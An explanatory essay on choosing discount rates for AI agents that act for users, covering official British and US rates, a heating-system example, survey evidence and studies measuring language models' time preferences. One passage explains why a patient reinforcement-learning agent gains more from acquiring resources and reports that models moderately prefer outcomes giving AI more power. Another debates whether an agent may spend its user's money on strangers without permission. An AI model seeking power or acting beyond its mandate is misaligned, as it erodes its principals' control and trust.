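People who agree on a discount rate for money can still disagree about other benefits if they reached that rate for different reasons. Suppose two advisers both recommend 2% for money. One has a ρ of zero and gets the whole 2% from economic growth, while the other has a ρ of 1% and gets the rest from growth. A year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer, so only ρ applies to it. If that year is 50 years away, the first adviser gives it full weight and the second gives it 61%.

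The survey question also covered only public projects with effects more than 100 years ahead, and respondents gave a risk-free rate, which applies to benefits that are certain or that an analyst has already marked down for risk. Their median of 2% is therefore little help to an agent choosing a rate for a user's energy bills over the next 20 years.

### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall

Disagreement about the rate can itself be a reason to use a lower one for the distant future, as Weitzman argued in 1998. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% and will stay the same for centuries. Present values depend on discount factors, so Weitzman averages those and then finds the constant rate that would give the same result. Averaging the two rates themselves would instead give 3%.

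| Delay | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 2.96% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.79% |
| 30 years | 0.742 | 0.231 | 0.487 | 2.43% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.68% |
| 200 years | 0.137 | 0.00006 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

After a century, the 5% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1% scenario. Damage of $1 million in 100 years has a present value of about $189,000, compared with $52,000 at a constant 3%.

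The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead gives the opposite answer. A dollar invested for 100 years becomes $2.70 at 1% or $131.50 at 5%. The average is $67.10, which is what a constant rate of 4.3% would produce, and this rate rises with the time horizon. In 2010, Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle by showing that a planner should also allow for how much an extra dollar is worth in each scenario. Both methods then give the same result, a rate that falls towards its lowest possible value.

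The equivalent rate falls only if the uncertainty persists. If a fresh coin toss chose between 1% and 5% every year, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and the rate would stay at 2.96%. Freeman and Groom looked for persistence in British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found too little in the raw figures to make the rate fall much. They got a substantial fall only by allowing for a possible shift in the long-run pattern of growth. Many of the people they surveyed expected something like this, with growth dropping from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

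A falling rate can also cause the kind of reversals seen in people with present bias. Under the schedule Britain used until 2026, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 45. Suppose that waiting from year 35 to year 36 would increase a benefit by 3.2%. An analyst today would choose to wait, because the 3% rate applies. Ten years later, those dates are 25 and 26 years away, so an analyst who restarts the schedule would apply the 3.5% rate and refuse to wait. This change is sensible if the analyst has learned in the meantime that growth will be high, but an agent that restarts the schedule every January without learning anything new is inconsistent.

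### Britain's rate

Until 2003, the British government used a rate derived from what money would have earned in the private sector. It then switched to one derived from social welfare, which HM Treasury still set at 3.5% in guidance from February 2026. Growth accounted for 2 percentage points of that rate, calculated by multiplying an η of 1 by expected growth of 2% a year. The rate was lower for distant effects, at 3% for those more than 30 years away and 2.5% for those more than 75 years away.

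Under the guidance, the standard rate included 0.5% for ρ, but analysts had to repeat the calculation without it for proposals lasting more than 50 years. The difference between the two results showed how much ρ affected the answer. HM Treasury cited the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a policy causes large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

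The Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom, two of the four researchers behind the expert surveys, to review the rate in December 2025. Their report of June 2026 recommended 3%. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and left ρ at 0.5%. They also subtracted 0.5% for the chance of an economic disaster, because money put aside now would be especially valuable to people living through one:

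0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom warn against taking this figure literally. They compared it with foreign guidelines, survey answers and the return on inflation-protected British government bonds, which was about 2.2% over 20 years, and settled on 2%. They then added 1% for risk, because most public projects do best when the economy does well and so are worth least in hard times.

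The old rate also included 1% for risk, but mainly as an allowance for catastrophes. Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but justified it differently. Their reasoning implies a lower rate for projects that help most in bad times, such as preparing for pandemics. For these they recommend subtracting 0.5% instead of adding 1%, which gives a rate of 1.5%, provided the Treasury agrees to the exception.

For standard projects, the recommended rate falls to 2.5% after year 30 and to 2.25% after year 75. The heating system's $20,000 of damage would be worth about $1,555 today, up from $1,016 under the old schedule. The Treasury's extra test, which removed ρ from the old schedule, gives $1,548. The recommended rates therefore give people a century away almost the same weight as that test did, even though ρ hasn't changed. If the damage qualified for the lower rate because it would fall mostly on people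 in hard times, it would be worth about $6,780, so the judgement about risk matters far more here than half a percentage point of ρ.

Freeman and Groom would also drop the test without ρ. They think a present value should be the Treasury's single best estimate, and that fairness between generations should be discussed separately. They recommend showing ministers the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year. For effects beyond 125 years, they would stop using standard rates because small errors compound until the result means little.

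The Treasury announced the cut in the discount rate to 3% on 4 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), the Treasury wanted to give transport, housing and social projects a "fairer hearing". On 28 October, the day of the budget, it updated the approach to discounting in its *The Green Book* (2013), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026), and promised to review the rate every five years.

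The new rate came up in Parliament before it reached the manual. Britain had agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty on the Chagos Islands, and an opposition MP asked how the new rate affected the total cost. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the minister Uma Kumaran answered that the payments had not changed, at an average of £101 million a year in today's money, and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had. A constant £101 million a year for 99 years is worth about £2.9 billion under the old schedule and £3.3 billion under the one Freeman and Groom recommended. A change in the discount rate could also puzzle a user who sees an agent's estimate of a lifetime cost jump overnight.

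### America's rates

The discount rates set for US federal agencies have changed more. In 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to assess regulations at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximated the return on long-term government debt, and the 7% rate approximated the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023, under President Biden, the office replaced both rates with a default of 2%.

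The new figure reflects lower interest rates more than any change in ethics. OMB's *Appendix D* (2023), which belongs to the companion rules on public spending, explains that the office used the average inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt. The 3% had come from much the same measure twenty years earlier, when interest rates were higher. The office planned to update the appendix every three years.

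In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 guidance on regulations and bring back the 2003 version. Agencies went back to discount rates of 3% and 7%, which are based on returns from before 2003. For rules that affect future generations, the restored guidance lets them add a calculation at a lower positive rate. Damage of $1 million in 100 years has a present value of about $138,000 at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

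### Choosing a number for an agent

A developer who wants to avoid taking sides might adopt an official rate. The following present values for the heating system, which costs an extra $7,500, use the British and American rates, with each American rate held constant.

| Official rate | User's savings | Damage avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, until autumn 2026 | $7,106 | $1,016 | $8,122 |
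| Britain, as Freeman and Groom recommended | $7,439 | $1,555 | $8,994 |
| US, 2023 guidance: 2% | $8,176 | $2,761 | $10,937 |
| US, restored guidance: 3% | $7,439 | $1,041 | $8,480 |
| US, restored guidance: 7% | $5,297 | $23 | $5,320 |

The agent orders the better system at every rate except 7% if the damage counts, but only at 2% if the savings alone count. An agent that followed American guidance and looked only at the savings would have ordered the system in 2024 and turned it down in 2026, though the user's circumstances and wishes had not changed.

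The 2% rate that experts accept has a better claim to neutrality than any one government's rate because it doesn't change with elections, but it is less independent than it looks. Freeman and Groom helped to run the surveys of economists and philosophers, then advised the Treasury, and their review cites expert opinion and other countries' guidelines as support for 2%. Officials elsewhere may well cite the British rate in turn. The 2% rate also includes a view about ρ, and an expert who thinks ρ should be zero may accept the rate as a compromise without thinking it correct.

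A developer can often avoid choosing a discount rate by having the agent check whether the decision changes between 1% and 3%, the range in which 92% of the surveyed experts found a rate they could accept. If the agent counts the damage as well as the savings, the better heating system is worth about $16,400 at 1% and $8,480 at 3%, so the agent can order it at either rate. If it counts only the savings, the system is worth $9,023 at 1% and $7,439 at 3%, and the decision depends on the rate. Freeman and Groom oppose such ranges for government because each department could pick the rate that favors its project. An agent with one user can show that user both results and the undiscounted sums, and ask the user to decide.

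## One rate for the user's own future and another for other people's

Asking the user to decide makes sense for the energy savings, because the user pays for and receives them. But the user has no obvious right to decide for the people who would suffer the damage in 100 years. An intermediate position therefore gives the agent two rates. It lets the user discount their own later welfare as steeply as they like, but doesn't let the agent use the user's impatience as grounds for discounting anyone else's.

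The agent applies the user's own discount rate to the user's future and a social discount rate to everyone else's. This rule doesn't specify how the agent finds the user's rate. It could infer the rate from the user's choices as they are, or correct them for present bias first.

### Within one life and between lives

A user who spends $500 now instead of saving it enjoys the money and later goes without, so nobody else has a complaint if the user regrets it. But when a user saves $500 in a way that damages a stranger's home, the stranger pays for the repairs without having agreed to it or getting anything in return. Impatience explains why the user would rather have money today than next year, but it is no reason to give the stranger's loss less weight.

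Several economists make the same distinction. *The Social Evaluation of Intergenerational Policies and Its Application to Integrated Assessment*, by Kaplow, Moyer and Weisbach, treats discounting by individuals as an empirical matter that determines how they behave, and discounting by an outside evaluator as an ethical one. Kaplow (2007) regards discounting between generations as a question of distributive justice, like how to share resources among people alive today. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, compares it to valuing people in Asia differently from people in Africa. Dasgupta has built the distinction into the Ramsey formula. In his version, as described by Mintz-Woo (2021) in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, a generation may discount within its own lifetime as it prefers, but ρ between generations is zero.

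The usual defence of letting people follow their own impatience is that they should be free to run their own lives. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, calls this defence irrelevant when the effects fall mostly on future generations. He also uses an argument of Broome's that could undermine applying the user's own rate even to the user's own future. The argument is that freedom is valuable because people make their own choices, so if someone else is going to choose anyway, they should do what is best for the people affected, even if those people would have chosen differently. Robinson has governments in mind, and the argument is weaker when applied to an agent that the user picked and can overrule.

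The distinction between the user's own future and other people's is also less sharp than it looks. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* discusses the view that the stages of one person's life are as separate as different people are. Earlier, a similar idea of Parfit's served to excuse people who neglect their own future, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If the user at 70 is like another person, the user at 30 may have no more right to neglect that older self than to neglect a stranger, in which case the agent should use the social rate for everyone. Few people would go that far, but many would be uneasy about an agent that helped a 30-year-old leave their older self with nothing.

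A different problem arises when an agent acts for many people of different ages. Cropper and Portney's *Discounting and the Evaluation of Life-Saving Programs* describes two steps for valuing the benefits of these programs. The analyst discounts the benefits to the start of each person's life, then discounts from there to the present. If everyone discounts their own welfare at 3% a year, and the analyst gives every life equal weight in the second step, a year of welfare at age 70 counts for about 23% as much as a year at age 20, even if the two people are alive at the same time. Respecting everyone's impatience in this way favours the young over the old. An agent with one user avoids the problem by applying that user's rate to nobody else, but an agent managing a pension fund could not.

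### The heating case at one rate and at two

The table compares the better heating system's benefits with its extra cost of $7,500. The 20% rate might be that of a very impatient user or one with high-interest debts. The 5.5% is Nordhaus's later rate, the 4% is what the user's account pays, and the 1.4% is Stern's rate.

| Rate for the user | Rate for others | User's savings | Damage avoided | Total | Worth $7,500? |
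|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $2,435 | about $0 | $2,435 | No |
| 5.5% | 5.5% | $5,975 | $95 | $6,070 | No |
| 4% | 4% | $6,795 | $396 | $7,191 | No |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | $8,670 | $4,980 | $13,650 | Yes |
| 4% | 1.4% | $6,795 | $4,980 | $11,775 | Yes |
| 20% | 1.4% | $2,435 | $4,980 | $7,415 | No |

If the agent uses a single rate, the better system passes only at 1.4%. With 4% for the user and 1.4% for others, the savings fall $705 short, but the avoided damage is worth about seven times that shortfall. The agent would then order the better system for other people's sake. It would do the same with any rate for others below about 3.4%, which includes all of the 1% to 3% range that most of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues could accept.

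The first row shows the result of applying a user's own discount rate to other people. At 20% a year, about $83 million of damage a century from now counts the same as $1 of damage today.

In the last row, the better system fails by $85, even though the agent counts the damage at its full $4,980. A high discount rate for the user makes the savings worth less, so helping others costs this user more. That is reasonable if the user is paying 20% on a debt. If the user is merely impatient and has money earning 4% in the account, the agent should discount the savings at 4%, and the better system passes.

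### Whether the money could do more elsewhere

The two-rate agent makes its user $705 worse off, which looks wasteful under the opportunity-cost argument. If the user bought the ordinary system and invested $396 at 4% for the people harmed, the investment would grow enough to cover all $20,000 of damage when the damage occurred. The user would be $309 better off than with the better system, and those people would be no worse off.

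*The Social Discount Rate* answers that the analyst should point out the better alternative and that it should replace the proposed policy. But an alternative helps only if someone carries it out. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that ignores this condition. As Robinson describes it, a policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. By that test, the $396 counts in favour of the ordinary system even if the user keeps it.

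Few users who turn down a better heating system will open a trust fund for strangers instead. Heirs or creditors could also empty such a fund. Even if the user put in the full $705, the fund would have to earn 3.4% a year after costs to reach $20,000, so a yearly charge of 0.6% would use up the whole margin.

Money may also be a poor substitute for what the damage destroys. Heal argues that manufactured goods can't replace some of what nature provides, such as water and basic foods. Suppose repairing the damage would cost $20,000 at today's prices, and repair prices rise 1% a year faster than other prices. The bill would be about $54,000, and the fund would need $1,071 today, which is more than the better system costs the user.

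The objection is stronger when the alternative doesn't have to last a century. If the user could prevent the same damage by paying $300 to insulate a neighbour's roof, the agent should suggest it. If the user agrees, the agent can order the ordinary system and pay for the roof. If not, it still has to choose between the two heating systems.

### Putting both effects on one scale

Using two rates can also make an agent procrastinate. Suppose another measure costs the user $6,000 and prevents $20,000 of damage 100 years after the user pays for it. It fails today because the avoided damage is worth only $4,980 at 1.4%. If the user would pay in ten years instead, the cost has a present value of $4,053 at 4% and the benefit $4,334 at 1.4%, so the plan passes. Ten years later, the figures are $6,000 and $4,980 again, so the agent postpones the measure for another ten years, and keeps doing so indefinitely.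 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin raised this problem for health programmes in 1983.

Economists can compare the two effects at a single rate by multiplying each dollar taken from investment by the shadow price of capital, which is the present value, at the social rate, of all the consumption that a dollar of investment eventually pays for. Supporters of a low social rate use this method to allow for opportunity cost. Robinson traces the idea to work by Kenneth Arrow, Martin Feldstein and David Bradford.

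In the heating case, suppose the user pays for the better system from the account and puts the savings back into it. After 20 years, the account holds $1,544 less than it would have with the ordinary system. If the user would have spent that money at the end of the 20 years, the loss discounted at 1.4% is $1,169 today. The shadow price is therefore $1.66 for each dollar of the original $705 loss. The avoided damage is worth $4,980 at the same rate, well above the $1,169 loss, so the better system passes.

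The shadow price rises the longer the money would have stayed invested. If the user would have left it invested for 50 years, the loss is worth about $2,500. At about 77 years, the loss reaches $4,980, and beyond that the better system is no longer justified. But by then the account would probably belong to the user's heirs, who are also other people, so the two-rate position discounts their loss at 1.4% too.

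With a single rate for all consumption, the agent also stops postponing the $6,000 measure, because the measure fails whether the agent considers it for today or for ten years from now. But the agent now discounts the user's own later spending at 1.4%, whatever the user prefers. This doesn't change the choice of heating system if the user would spend the money after 20 years, because the user's loss is $705 at their own rate and $1,169 at the social rate, both far less than $4,980.

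The shadow price depends on where the money comes from. For public spending, Mintz-Woo cites Arrow's view that taxes mostly displace consumption, which would keep the shadow price close to 1. An agent with access to a user's accounts may be able to see whether the $7,500 would come from a pension or a holiday budget.

### How people discount strangers' futures

A developer might look for the rate for other people by asking the public. Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). In one question, people chose between two pollution programmes with the same cost, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the terms to narrow down each person's rate.

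The median respondent valued saving one life now as much as saving 2.3 lives in five years, six in 25 years or about 44 in 100 years. These answers imply yearly rates of 16.8% over five years and 3.8% over a century. An agent that applied the 44-to-1 ratio to the damage from the heating system would value that damage at about $455. If it also discounted the savings at 4%, the better system would fall $250 short of breaking even.

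Respondents also seemed to treat lives much like money. Their median discount rate for money over five years was 20%, and people who always took $10,000 immediately rather than wait for more also discounted lives more steeply. This counts against the view that people already use separate rates for their own future and other people's.

Among Washington-area respondents who always chose to save lives now, 31% said that technology would provide ways to save people later, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Neither reason implies that a later death matters less. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference. If an agent's forecast of the damage already allows for better technology, a discount rate taken from this survey would partly count that technology twice.

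The results also depend on how the question is asked. Shane Frederick gave 401 people different versions of the survey in 2003, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation, and the other would save 100 each in the respondent's generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Eighty percent of respondents chose the equal split.

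Graham and colleagues then put similar questions to nearly 10,000 British adults. One health policy would save 3 million lives in the respondent's generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. Another would save 2 million in each. A third would save nobody in the respondent's generation and 3 million in each of the next two. Anyone who gives their grandchildren's generation any less weight than their own should prefer the first policy to the second. Only 13% chose the first, while 54% chose the second and 26% chose the third.

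Graham and colleagues worried that people were choosing equal shares without thinking about how much each generation mattered. They replaced that option with one that would save 1 million, 2 million and 3 million lives, so that later generations gained most. Of the respondents, 51% still chose this option, and support for the policy favouring their own generation rose only to 23%. When the question was about floods instead of lives, about three in ten people favoured their own generation.

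These questions mention respondents' children and grandchildren, whereas the heating system's damage would fall on strangers. Across six studies with 5,095 Americans, *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that people favoured present lives more strongly as the chance of helping future people became less certain, especially when those people were more distant.

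Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China for *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* Most said they cared about future generations, and many would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them, yet many did not support specific policies to do so. A developer could therefore find public support for a steep discount rate or for no discounting, depending on which survey it used.

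### Consumers and citizens

People may also want a lower rate when they vote than when they shop. Arthur Pigou, an early welfare economist, argued that governments should protect the future from people's irrational impatience. Stephen Marglin called this "authoritarian" in 1963 and insisted that public policy should follow people's own time preferences. But as Robinson recounts, Marglin and Otto Eckstein didn't think that shopping and saving revealed all of those preferences. They argued that people have separate preferences for private and collective decisions, with a lower discount rate for public projects.

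In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen analysed a reason for the difference that doesn't require two sets of preferences. Part of his argument concerns what he called the isolation paradox. Suppose a user discounts other people's later losses at 1.4%, and also counts each dollar other people lose, now or later, as 10 cents. Preventing the heating system's damage is then worth $498 to this user, so they won't give up $705 for it.

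Now suppose that 1,000 such households vote on whether everyone must install the better system. Each voter would lose $705 and would count their neighbours' losses as about another $70,000. But preventing the damage from all 1,000 heating systems is worth $498,000 to each voter, so they all vote yes. When shopping, the user acts as if they discounted the damage at about 3.8%, but as a voter they would accept a cost of up to about $4,900 per household, which implies a rate of about 1.4%. The rates differ because a shopper gives up their own money, which they count in full, while a voter decides mostly about other people's money, which they count at the same 10 cents on the dollar as the future losses.

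Each voter would still like their own household to be exempt, so the rule needs enforcement. Sen contrasts this with an assurance problem, in which people are willing to do their part if they can be sure others will too.

The argument supports a rule that binds everyone more than it supports an agent that spends $705 of one user's money while the neighbours spend nothing. A user can vote for a low social rate and, without contradiction, tell their agent not to apply it unless others do too. Robinson notes that other economists disputed whether the difference between private and collective preferences should matter for policy.

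### The agent's mandate

A private agent has only the authority its user gives it, unlike a government, which can tax people to protect the future and has to answer to voters for it. If the user asked for a heating system and said nothing about strangers, an agent that accepts a $705 loss for strangers' benefit is in effect donating the user's money without permission. Greaves describes moral theories that allow people to put themselves and those close to them first, for example by paying for an expensive holiday instead of giving the money to charity. An agent that refused to book the holiday because a charity could do more good with the money would be overstepping its role.

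Defenders of the two-rate position reply that users can't delegate authority they don't have. A user has no right to pour old heating oil into a neighbour's well, so they can't authorise an agent to do it, whether the neighbour would fall ill tomorrow or in 30 years. The ordinary heating system also causes damage, so choosing it differs from declining to give to charity. Some writers in Greaves's survey hold that future people have rights that others may not violate even for a greater overall good. A vote wouldn't settle the matter either. Robinson quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a democratic decision to favour the present deserved no special respect, partly because the future people it injures are absent.

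Taken literally, this reply would rule out too much. If users had no authority to cause any harm, the agent would have to order the better system even if it cost an extra $100,000, and it could hardly ever book a flight. Almost everything people do imposes some small harm or risk on others, and both law and ordinary morality allow much of it. The agent therefore has to weigh the harm against the user's interests, and the user may be entitled to put their own interests first. With rates of 4% and 1.4%, the better system is worth ordering as long as the user values each dollar of strangers' losses at more than about 14 cents.

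The lack of a mandate may limit how much of the user's money an agent can spend on other people. But like partiality towards family, that limit applies equally to strangers alive now and strangers born later, so it doesn't justify discounting future strangers' losses at the user's 20% rate. The agent could ask the user how much a stranger's loss should count compared with their own, and use the social rate to compare losses at different dates.

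## The time preferences AI systems show today

If a developer avoids these disputes by telling the agent nothing about time, the agent's choices will still imply a discount rate. That rate will come from the language model inside the agent, and neither the user nor the developer will have chosen it. Researchers have begun to measure these rates. Some models give advice that puts the future ahead of the present, while others turn down 20 times as much money rather than wait a week.

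### The discount factor used in training

Developers do set one discount factor themselves, but it measures something else. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The developer chooses a discount factor, written γ, and the program learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. A step may be a move in a game or a word in an answer, so γ doesn't correspond to any yearly rate. Developers often lower it simply because distant rewards make learning slow and unstable.

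A language model that learns to give financial advice this way is rewarded when a person or another program rates its answer. The rating comes soon after the answer, whether the question was about tonight's dinner or a pension in 40 years. The discount factor γ applies only to the rating, so it does not discount the pension. If raters like prudent advice, the model can learn to recommend heavy saving whatever the value of γ. Researchers therefore have to look at a trained model's choices to find out what time preference it shows.

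γ matters more directly for an agent that pursues its own reward over a long series of actions. Money, computing power and access to accounts help with almost any goal, but mostly later on, so a far-sighted agent has more reason to acquire them. Suppose that acquiring some resource costs an agent 1 unit of reward now and brings in 0.1 at every later step. Those later rewards are worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.9 if γ is 0.9 and 9.9 if γ is 0.99. The agent with the higher γ acquires the resource and the other doesn't.

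The argument applies only to an agent that is patient, has a goal that outlasts its current task, and can keep what it acquires. An agent whose job ends once the heating is fixed gains nothing from holding resources next year. Short-sighted agents are dangerous in other ways, because they have little reason to avoid harm that comes later.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred language models' values from their choices between pairs of outcomes. The models moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI more power without force, and this preference didn't grow with model size. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, though a few capable ones were exceptions. Because the models chose between written descriptions, the results are weak evidence of how an agent with access to a bank account would act. A model that tells its user to save a lot also isn't acquiring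 anything for itself, because the money stays in the user's account.

### Financial advice over a lifetime

The most detailed measurement comes from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write to an AI financial adviser. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers dropped answers that seemed AI-written or too vague, which left 952 people. Most wrote only a few dozen words, and about a third gave a dollar amount when describing their finances.

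The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives. Each simulated person starts work at 22 with no wealth, retires at 65 and dies by 90, and goes through pay rises, job losses, taxes and market swings modelled on American data. Every year, the simulation picked a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the written advice into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed the advice exactly. The next year, GPT-5.2 received a new prompt, with no memory of its last answer.

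In one case, the simulated person was 26, took home $62,223 a year and had $24,380 saved. The prompt came from someone who found it hard to justify spending and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested having an emergency fund, automatically investing perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. After the smaller model converted this advice into dollar amounts, the simulated person saved $17,845 that year, or 29% of take-home pay.

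To express such advice as a time preference, Choukhmane and colleagues modeled a fully rational saver in the same simulated economy. They then looked for the levels of patience and risk aversion that would make this saver's wealth and shareholdings match those of the people who followed the advice.

| Model | Who wrote the prompts | Yearly discount factor | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Survey respondents | 1.034 | −3.3% |
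| GPT-5.6 Terra | Survey respondents | 1.032 | −3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Survey respondents | 1.054 | −5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | The researchers | 0.990 | 1.0% |

A discount factor above 1 means the saver gives more weight to next year's welfare than to this year's. At a factor of 1.034, a 30-year-old would give their welfare at 60 about 2.7 times the weight of their welfare today.

These are rates of pure time preference (ρ), because the discount factor in the simulation applies to welfare. The rate on money can still be positive. The saver's estimated risk aversion of 5.3 is η in the Ramsey formula, so if their spending grows by 1% a year, they discount money at about −3.3% + 5.3 × 1% = 2%. The patience affects how much the user saves in total, and so how much they have to live on now.

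Few people would say on reflection that their welfare this year matters less than their welfare next year, and Choukhmane and colleagues call the discount factor unrealistically high. They consider two explanations for it. People may want to leave money to their heirs, a motive the rational saver in the simulation lacks, but respondents rarely mentioned this. Or the advice may be paternalistic. People often save less than an adviser tells them to, so an adviser who wants them to save enough has to recommend more than that.

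If the second explanation is right, the advice becomes wrong once an agent carries it out. Suppose a user ought to save $300 a month and usually manages three-quarters of any target. An adviser who recommends $400 gets the user to save $300, but an agent that moves the $400 itself would take $100 too much every month.

Rules of thumb may also account for part of the apparent patience. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's wealth, in line with a rule that many human advisers use. The rational saver almost always withdrew more. When a simulated person lost their job, recommended spending fell by about half, along with their income, even if they had plenty of savings, whereas the rational saver barely cut back. A patient person would have no reason to cut spending so sharply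 in a bad year, which suggests that the model was tying spending to income instead of planning over a lifetime.

The wording of the prompt changed the result more than the choice of model did. The researchers' own prompt gave GPT-5.2 all the relevant facts about the person, stated assumptions about returns, taxes and pensions, and told it to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. The implied ρ rose to 1%, close to ordinary estimates for people. Spending also fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. In a separate check, the researchers kept the respondents' wording but added the missing facts and asked directly for dollar amounts. The advice hardly changed, so framing the task as lifetime planning seems to have mattered more than the added facts.

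Respondents' wording also affected the advice. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, the recommended saving rate was about ten percentage points lower, which is what a sensible adviser would do. A less welcome difference was that prompts by people who hadn't used AI for financial advice before led to about $100,000 less wealth at 60 than prompts by people who had, almost entirely because the advice was to save less. The advice also varied randomly. When the researchers ran the same person's prompt five times, the recommended spending for the year had a median standard deviation of about $3,200.

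### Small sums and short delays

Models also look patient in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, which uses a questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The answers give a daily hyperbolic discount rate, k. It was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and 0.0016 for the larger Qwen3-8B and for versions of Claude and Gemini. Even when the researchers told the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, k stayed below 0.005, while an earlier study found about 0.013 for people without an addiction.

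A sum keeps 35% of its value after a year at a k of 0.005 and 17% at a k of 0.013. The models were therefore more patient than people, but not patient by the standards of household finance. A k of 0.0016 a day gives a discount rate of 58% over the first year. An agent that applied that k to the heating system would value the 20 years of savings at about $1,970, compared with $6,795 at the 4% interest the user's account pays.

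The low figures also depended on the method. In a further test on the two Qwen models, the researchers varied the later sum until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a mean k of 0.076, about six times the human figure, and a median of 0.018. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. On one of the other 17, it still chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and wrote that the money could be useful for immediate needs.

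Some answers fit no time preference. In the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched when the later sum rose to $925. Both times, it wrote nearly the same reasoning in favor of taking the money today. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had at once, and mentioned impulse control.

### Whether models notice a deadline

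Before an agent can discount sensibly, it has to notice whether a benefit will arrive in time to be useful. The same researchers tested this on 30 models with 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts said that only results within one, two or five years mattered. For those prompts, the $20,000 was the right answer however patient the model was, because the larger sum would come too late.

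Only leading commercial models passed reliably, with several Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 among those choosing correctly 95–100% of the time. The main Qwen model in the study, a version of Qwen3-4B without step-by-step reasoning, was right about half the time, because with these deadlines it nearly always picked whichever option came first. The Claude models seem to have taken the sooner sum for any deadline under ten years. That rule gives the right answer here, but it would fail if the larger sum arrived after three years and the deadline was five.

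Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 88%. This takes less patience than it seems, because waiting nine and a half extra years to turn $20,000 into $100,000 earns about 18.5% a year, and anyone with a discount rate below that should wait. At $500,000, the return is about 40% a year. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 only 62.5% of the time but always waited for the larger amounts, so its choices responded to the return. Those choices are still compatible with a discount rate of 15%, at which the heating system's savings would be worth only about $3,130.

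Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. These answers mostly show a habit of picking the second option, although averaging them makes the model look moderately patient. An agent with this habit could buy a different heating system depending on how the supplier's website sorted its products.

### Accepting and rejecting job offers

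Another experiment produced extreme impatience. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the role of an unemployed worker who collects a daily benefit and receives one job offer a day, with wages drawn from a known range. A worker who accepts an offer earns that wage every day from then on. The worker has a small chance of dying each day, and the prompt tells the model to maximise lifetime income.

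The lowest wage a worker accepts depends on how patient they are. In a simpler version, the benefit is $100 a day, today's offer is $150, and the worker knows that tomorrow's will be $200. Rejecting today's offer costs the worker $50 today and earns them an extra $50 on every later day. If d is the daily discount factor, the later gains are worth $50 × d/(1 − d), which equals the $50 cost when d is 0.5. A worker who takes the $150 therefore has a daily discount factor below 0.5.

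On average, the models' choices implied discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8 per period. At a factor of 0.8 per day, money a week away keeps 21% of its value. The estimates varied widely for the same model and prompt. Cook and colleagues had expected some impatience, because developers train models to satisfy users quickly, with limited information and few follow-up questions.

Often no discount factor could explain a model's choices. The researchers first checked whether the model had a clear wage threshold, rejecting most offers below it and accepting most above it. They then looked for a discount factor that would make that threshold rational.

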